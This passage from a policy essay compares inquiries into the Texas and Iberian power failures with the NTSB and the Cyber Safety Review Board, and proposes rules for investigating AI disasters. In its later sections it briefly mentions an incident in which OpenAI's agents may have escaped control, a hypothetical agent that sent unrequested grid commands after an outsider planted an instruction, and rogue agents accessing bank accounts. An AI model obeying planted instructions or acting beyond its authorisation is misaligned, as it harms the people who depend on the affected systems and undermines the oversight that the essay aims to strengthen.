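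No pollster appears to have asked Texans the same question before and after the final report, so it isn't possible to tell whether the report changed anyone's mind. In a poll taken six months after it, 41 percent of Texas Republicans said renewables had contributed to the failure and 36 percent said they had not caused it (Deiseroth, 2022, *Texas Voters Support Expanding Clean Energy Production and Strengthening Regulations*). In February 2021, 41 percent of Republicans had also blamed renewables, but that poll was national and worded differently. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, conducted both polls, and its 2022 question combined the cause of the failure with what the state should do about renewable energy.

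The report didn't end the argument. Inside Climate News' *One Year Later* (2022) reported that state officials were still blaming wind. But people could support the same remedy without agreeing on the cause. Henson and Blank's *Texans see multiple causes of February's winter storm outages* reported that 84 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats in a March 2021 poll wanted the state to make energy companies prepare their facilities for cold weather. In June, five months before the final report, Abbott signed a law requiring much of this.

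An earlier inquiry by FERC and NERC, into a 2011 freeze in Texas, was right about the cause but achieved much less. It recommended similar preparations, and Texas left most of them voluntary.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025. That afternoon, El Cronista's *Corte de luz masivo en España* (2025) reported that investigators were looking into a possible cyberattack. Other people suspected Spain's heavy use of solar power.

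Over the next two days, Spain's state polling institute (CIS) interviewed 1,752 people, according to EFE's *El PSOE sigue liderando la estimación de voto*. Of those, 46 percent blamed an accident or a failure in the electricity system, and 27 percent blamed a deliberate act. The table, from CIS's *Encuesta flash sobre el apagón eléctrico del 28 de abril* (2025), groups respondents by whether they voted in 2023 for the governing Socialists, the conservative Partido Popular or Vox, a party further to the right.

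| Answer | Socialists (%) | Partido Popular (%) | Vox (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident or failure in the electricity system | 53 | 51 | 38 |
| Deliberate act, such as a cyberattack | 22 | 27 | 33 |
| Another cause | 8 | 9 | 24 |
| The government gave enough information that day | 54 | 8 | 4 |

Socialist and Partido Popular voters differed by 46 points over the government's information but by only 2 points over whether the cause was an "accident or failure". So partisans can differ widely in how they regard the government without differing much over the cause, at least before parties have chosen their explanations. The 2-point gap may also understate their disagreement, because someone who blamed too much solar power and someone who blamed a careless grid operator could both have chosen "accident or failure".

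The Spanish government reported on June 17, seven weeks after the blackout. According to AP, it blamed technical and planning errors and ruled out a cyberattack. According to slides from the government's inquiry, *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico*, the inquiry's cybersecurity team found no unauthorized access, no malicious software and no sign of an intruder moving between systems. The team did find security weaknesses, but none related to the blackout.

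European grid operators took longer. On October 3, their association, ENTSO-E, published an account of the sequence of events and left the underlying causes for a second report. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that some data were still missing. ENTSO-E (2026) published the final report on March 20, almost 11 months after the blackout, and concluded that many factors had interacted. The voltage had swung and then risen too high, and the grid had too little equipment controlling it. Generators disconnected, which pushed the voltage even higher and made others disconnect.

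Maturana and Blackburn (2026) quote the experts' description of a "perfect storm of multiple factors" and note that the left-wing government denied that renewable energy had put the grid at risk. In a speech the day before the first anniversary, the opposition Partido Popular (2026) dismissed the word "multifactorial" as more confusion. It said a Senate inquiry and independent bodies had unequivocally identified one ultimate cause, an imbalance between solar power and the large spinning generators that steady a grid.

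This was largely a dispute over which factor to call the cause. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, had said in October that the problem was the need for generation that controls voltage, not the presence of renewables, Ebre Digital reported. If solar plants don't control voltage and few other plants are running, people can describe the same situation as too much solar power or too little voltage control.

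There appears to be no poll from after either report showing, by party, what Spaniards thought the cause was. But the inquiries seem to have narrowed the political argument. By the first anniversary, the main opposition party was blaming solar power rather than hackers. Investigators could check computer records to see whether anyone had broken in, but the records couldn't settle which of several necessary factors deserved to be called the cause. An inquiry into an AI disaster would have the same problem deciding between a rogue AI and an accident.

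### What makes a finding credible

People who want an independent investigator for AI often cite the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It is separate from the agency that regulates aviation, so it can criticize the regulator as well as the airline. FERC, by contrast, helps set the rules for the American grid it investigated. ENTSO-E's 49-member panel included regulators, and its chairs came from two grid operators that the blackout had not affected. Spaniards who distrusted the panel could still object that grid operators were judging another grid operator.

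The NTSB can also take control of wreckage, copy records and issue subpoenas. It relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help, which creates a risk of bias, but it leads the investigation and writes the conclusions itself. It usually excludes lawyers and insurers.

The US National Transportation Safety Board looks for the probable cause of an accident and does not decide who is legally at fault. The law also bars people who sue for damages from using the board's reports in court. This gives a pilot or engineer less reason to hide a mistake. These protections are limited because courts admit factual reports by the board's investigators, and anyone can read the board's conclusions. After an AI disaster, a similar rule might make a developer's employees more willing to explain why they ignored a warning. The rule could also look like protection for the company, so prosecutors and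 victims would need to be able to gather the same evidence separately.

The board normally publishes a short preliminary report about a month after a crash, which gives the public some information during the full investigation, which often takes more than a year. It later publishes the interviews and data behind its conclusions, so outside experts can check its reasoning. After an AI disaster, a preliminary report could identify which system acted and on which commands, without guessing at anyone's motive.

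No more than three of the board's five members may belong to the same party. This makes it harder to dismiss a unanimous finding as one party's work, though it can't guarantee that both sides will trust the members. The safeguard is also weaker than it looks. The law lets the president remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet in 2025 Trump dismissed the board's Democratic vice chair, Alvin Brown, without publicly giving such a reason.

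### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States tried to copy this model for cyberattacks. In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government officials and experts from private companies. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in to its customers' email. The board could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies' cooperation.

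In January 2025, days after Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The department said it wanted to stop misuse of resources. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* says the dismissals derailed that investigation.

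New members would not have repaired the damage quickly. One dismissed member told Axios that the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, expected any new members to start almost from scratch, with little more than interview notes. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former adviser to the department predicted that the new committees would tell Trump what he wanted to hear. This was a guess, since nobody had yet been appointed, but it shows how dismissing members can discredit an inquiry's findings in advance.

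The board was easy to end because a president had created it by executive order. A board that Congress created by law, with its own budget and fixed terms for its members, would be harder to end. However, the NTSB's experience suggests that a determined president could still change its membership.

### What exists for AI

As of late 2026, the United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November on a proposal to create one. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported that House Democrats signaled in December that they would investigate AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas, but its majority chooses the witnesses and the questions, so supporters of the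 other party would have reason to doubt its findings, as with the Senate inquiry in Spain.

California's SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to report the July incident, requires companies to report some incidents but does not create a body to investigate them. Companies usually have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain the reports. From 2027, the state's emergency services office will publish a yearly summary that doesn't name companies. This system may help officials spot a pattern, but it won't help the public decide who was responsible for a particular disaster.

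The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models and imposing fines. The Commission is the closest thing to an investigator with legal powers, but it doesn't separate finding the cause from assigning blame, so companies have a reason to be guarded.

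The act has separate reporting rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run a power grid. These rules will have little effect for now because the EU has postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported.

In the United States, outsiders still depend largely on a company's consent, as METR's staff did when they agreed with OpenAI on their questions about the July incident. The one advantage of consent is speed. The outside investigators published their findings about five weeks after OpenAI's admission, whereas the final reports on the power failures took nine and almost eleven months. But a company that expects to look bad can refuse, and it has the most to lose in the worst disasters.

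### Whom a finding can influence

People who distrust institutions may distrust an inquiry too. On the Bayesian account, someone who thinks officials are hiding something may even take a reassuring report as evidence of a cover-up. This objection is sound, and designing the inquiry well can only partly answer it. A balanced board that publishes its evidence may persuade people who are unsure, but it won't persuade someone who thinks both parties and all the experts are working together.

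An inquiry can be useful even if the public still disagrees about the cause, but it only partly decides what courts, insurers and legislators do. American courts can't use the NTSB's conclusions in a damages case, so a jury might reach a different view of the cause from the same facts. Legislators may ignore a finding or disagree about what to do with it. Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* that the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was still urging Congress in July 2026 to end a months-long standoff over competing aviation safety measures.

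Regulators can act on an inquiry's findings without political agreement. The Texas inquiry made 28 recommendations, and FERC has since approved mandatory cold-weather standards for power plants. Plant operators have to follow those standards whether or not Republicans and Democrats agree about wind power.

Insurers can also agree to be bound by a finding, because they write the contracts. In 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association published model clauses for deciding whether a state was behind a cyberattack. The main test was whether the government of the country where the affected computers were had blamed another state. If that government took too long, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible, which it would have to prove. A policy could similarly make payment depend on an independent board's finding about an AI. That would settle who has to pay, even if neither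 the company nor its insurer believed the finding.

### Rules agreed before a disaster

A rule for when an investigation must begin is the easiest to agree on in advance. In Europe, officials rate grid incidents on a fixed scale. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that the Iberian blackout's rating of 3 was high enough to require an investigation. The investigation could therefore begin before anyone had decided whether hackers, solar plants or the grid operator had caused the blackout.

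AI laws tend to make reporting depend on what caused the harm. SB 53 requires companies to report, among other incidents, a "loss of control" of a model that causes death or injury, and people disagreed after July about whether OpenAI had lost control of its agents or never had it. Under the EU's high-risk rules, a company must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely, and normally no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. A company that doubted the link could wait until the deadline or argue that it had nothing to report. It would be better to require an investigation whenever the harm passes a certain size and an AI agent had access to the system that failed, because investigators could check both conditions within days.

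Agreeing on what counts as AI-caused is harder. If the term covers any harm that would not have happened without an AI, it will include ordinary thefts in which the criminal used one, and many faults in software that an AI helped to write. If it covers only harm that no person intended, a developer can avoid the label by blaming a saboteur. Companies would lobby for the narrow definition, and campaigners for the broad one.

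Investigators could answer a fixed list of questions, stating their confidence in each answer, instead of giving the disaster a single label. For the hypothetical power failure, they would report that the agent sent the commands, that the contractor had not asked for them, that an outsider had planted an instruction, and that a safety lock was missing. Politicians would still quote whichever answer suited them, but journalists could easily point to the answers they omitted, and a pollster could ask about each answer separately.

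Rules on keeping records would probably help most, because nobody can recreate a deleted log. The EU's rules for high-risk AI will require companies to keep logs for at least six months. That may be too short, since both final reports on the power failures took longer. After a serious incident, companies should have to keep their logs until the investigation ends.

The records also have to show who an agent was working for. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) describes a November 2026 letter in which two senators raised this problem. Several American banks had said they could not tell whether AI agents that accessed accounts were rogue or acting for customers. If agents had to identify the person or company behind them, a bank could record this before anything went wrong. Criminals would lie or use agents that ignored the rule, but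 an unidentified agent would at least stand out.

Finally, people have to believe that nobody has altered the records. Every hour, a company could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of its logs, which is a short code computed from them. Edited logs would produce a different code, so investigators could later check whether the logs had been changed. The outside body would not see customers' data. A fingerprint can't show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it, so investigators would still need to compare the company's logs with records from the victim's own machines.
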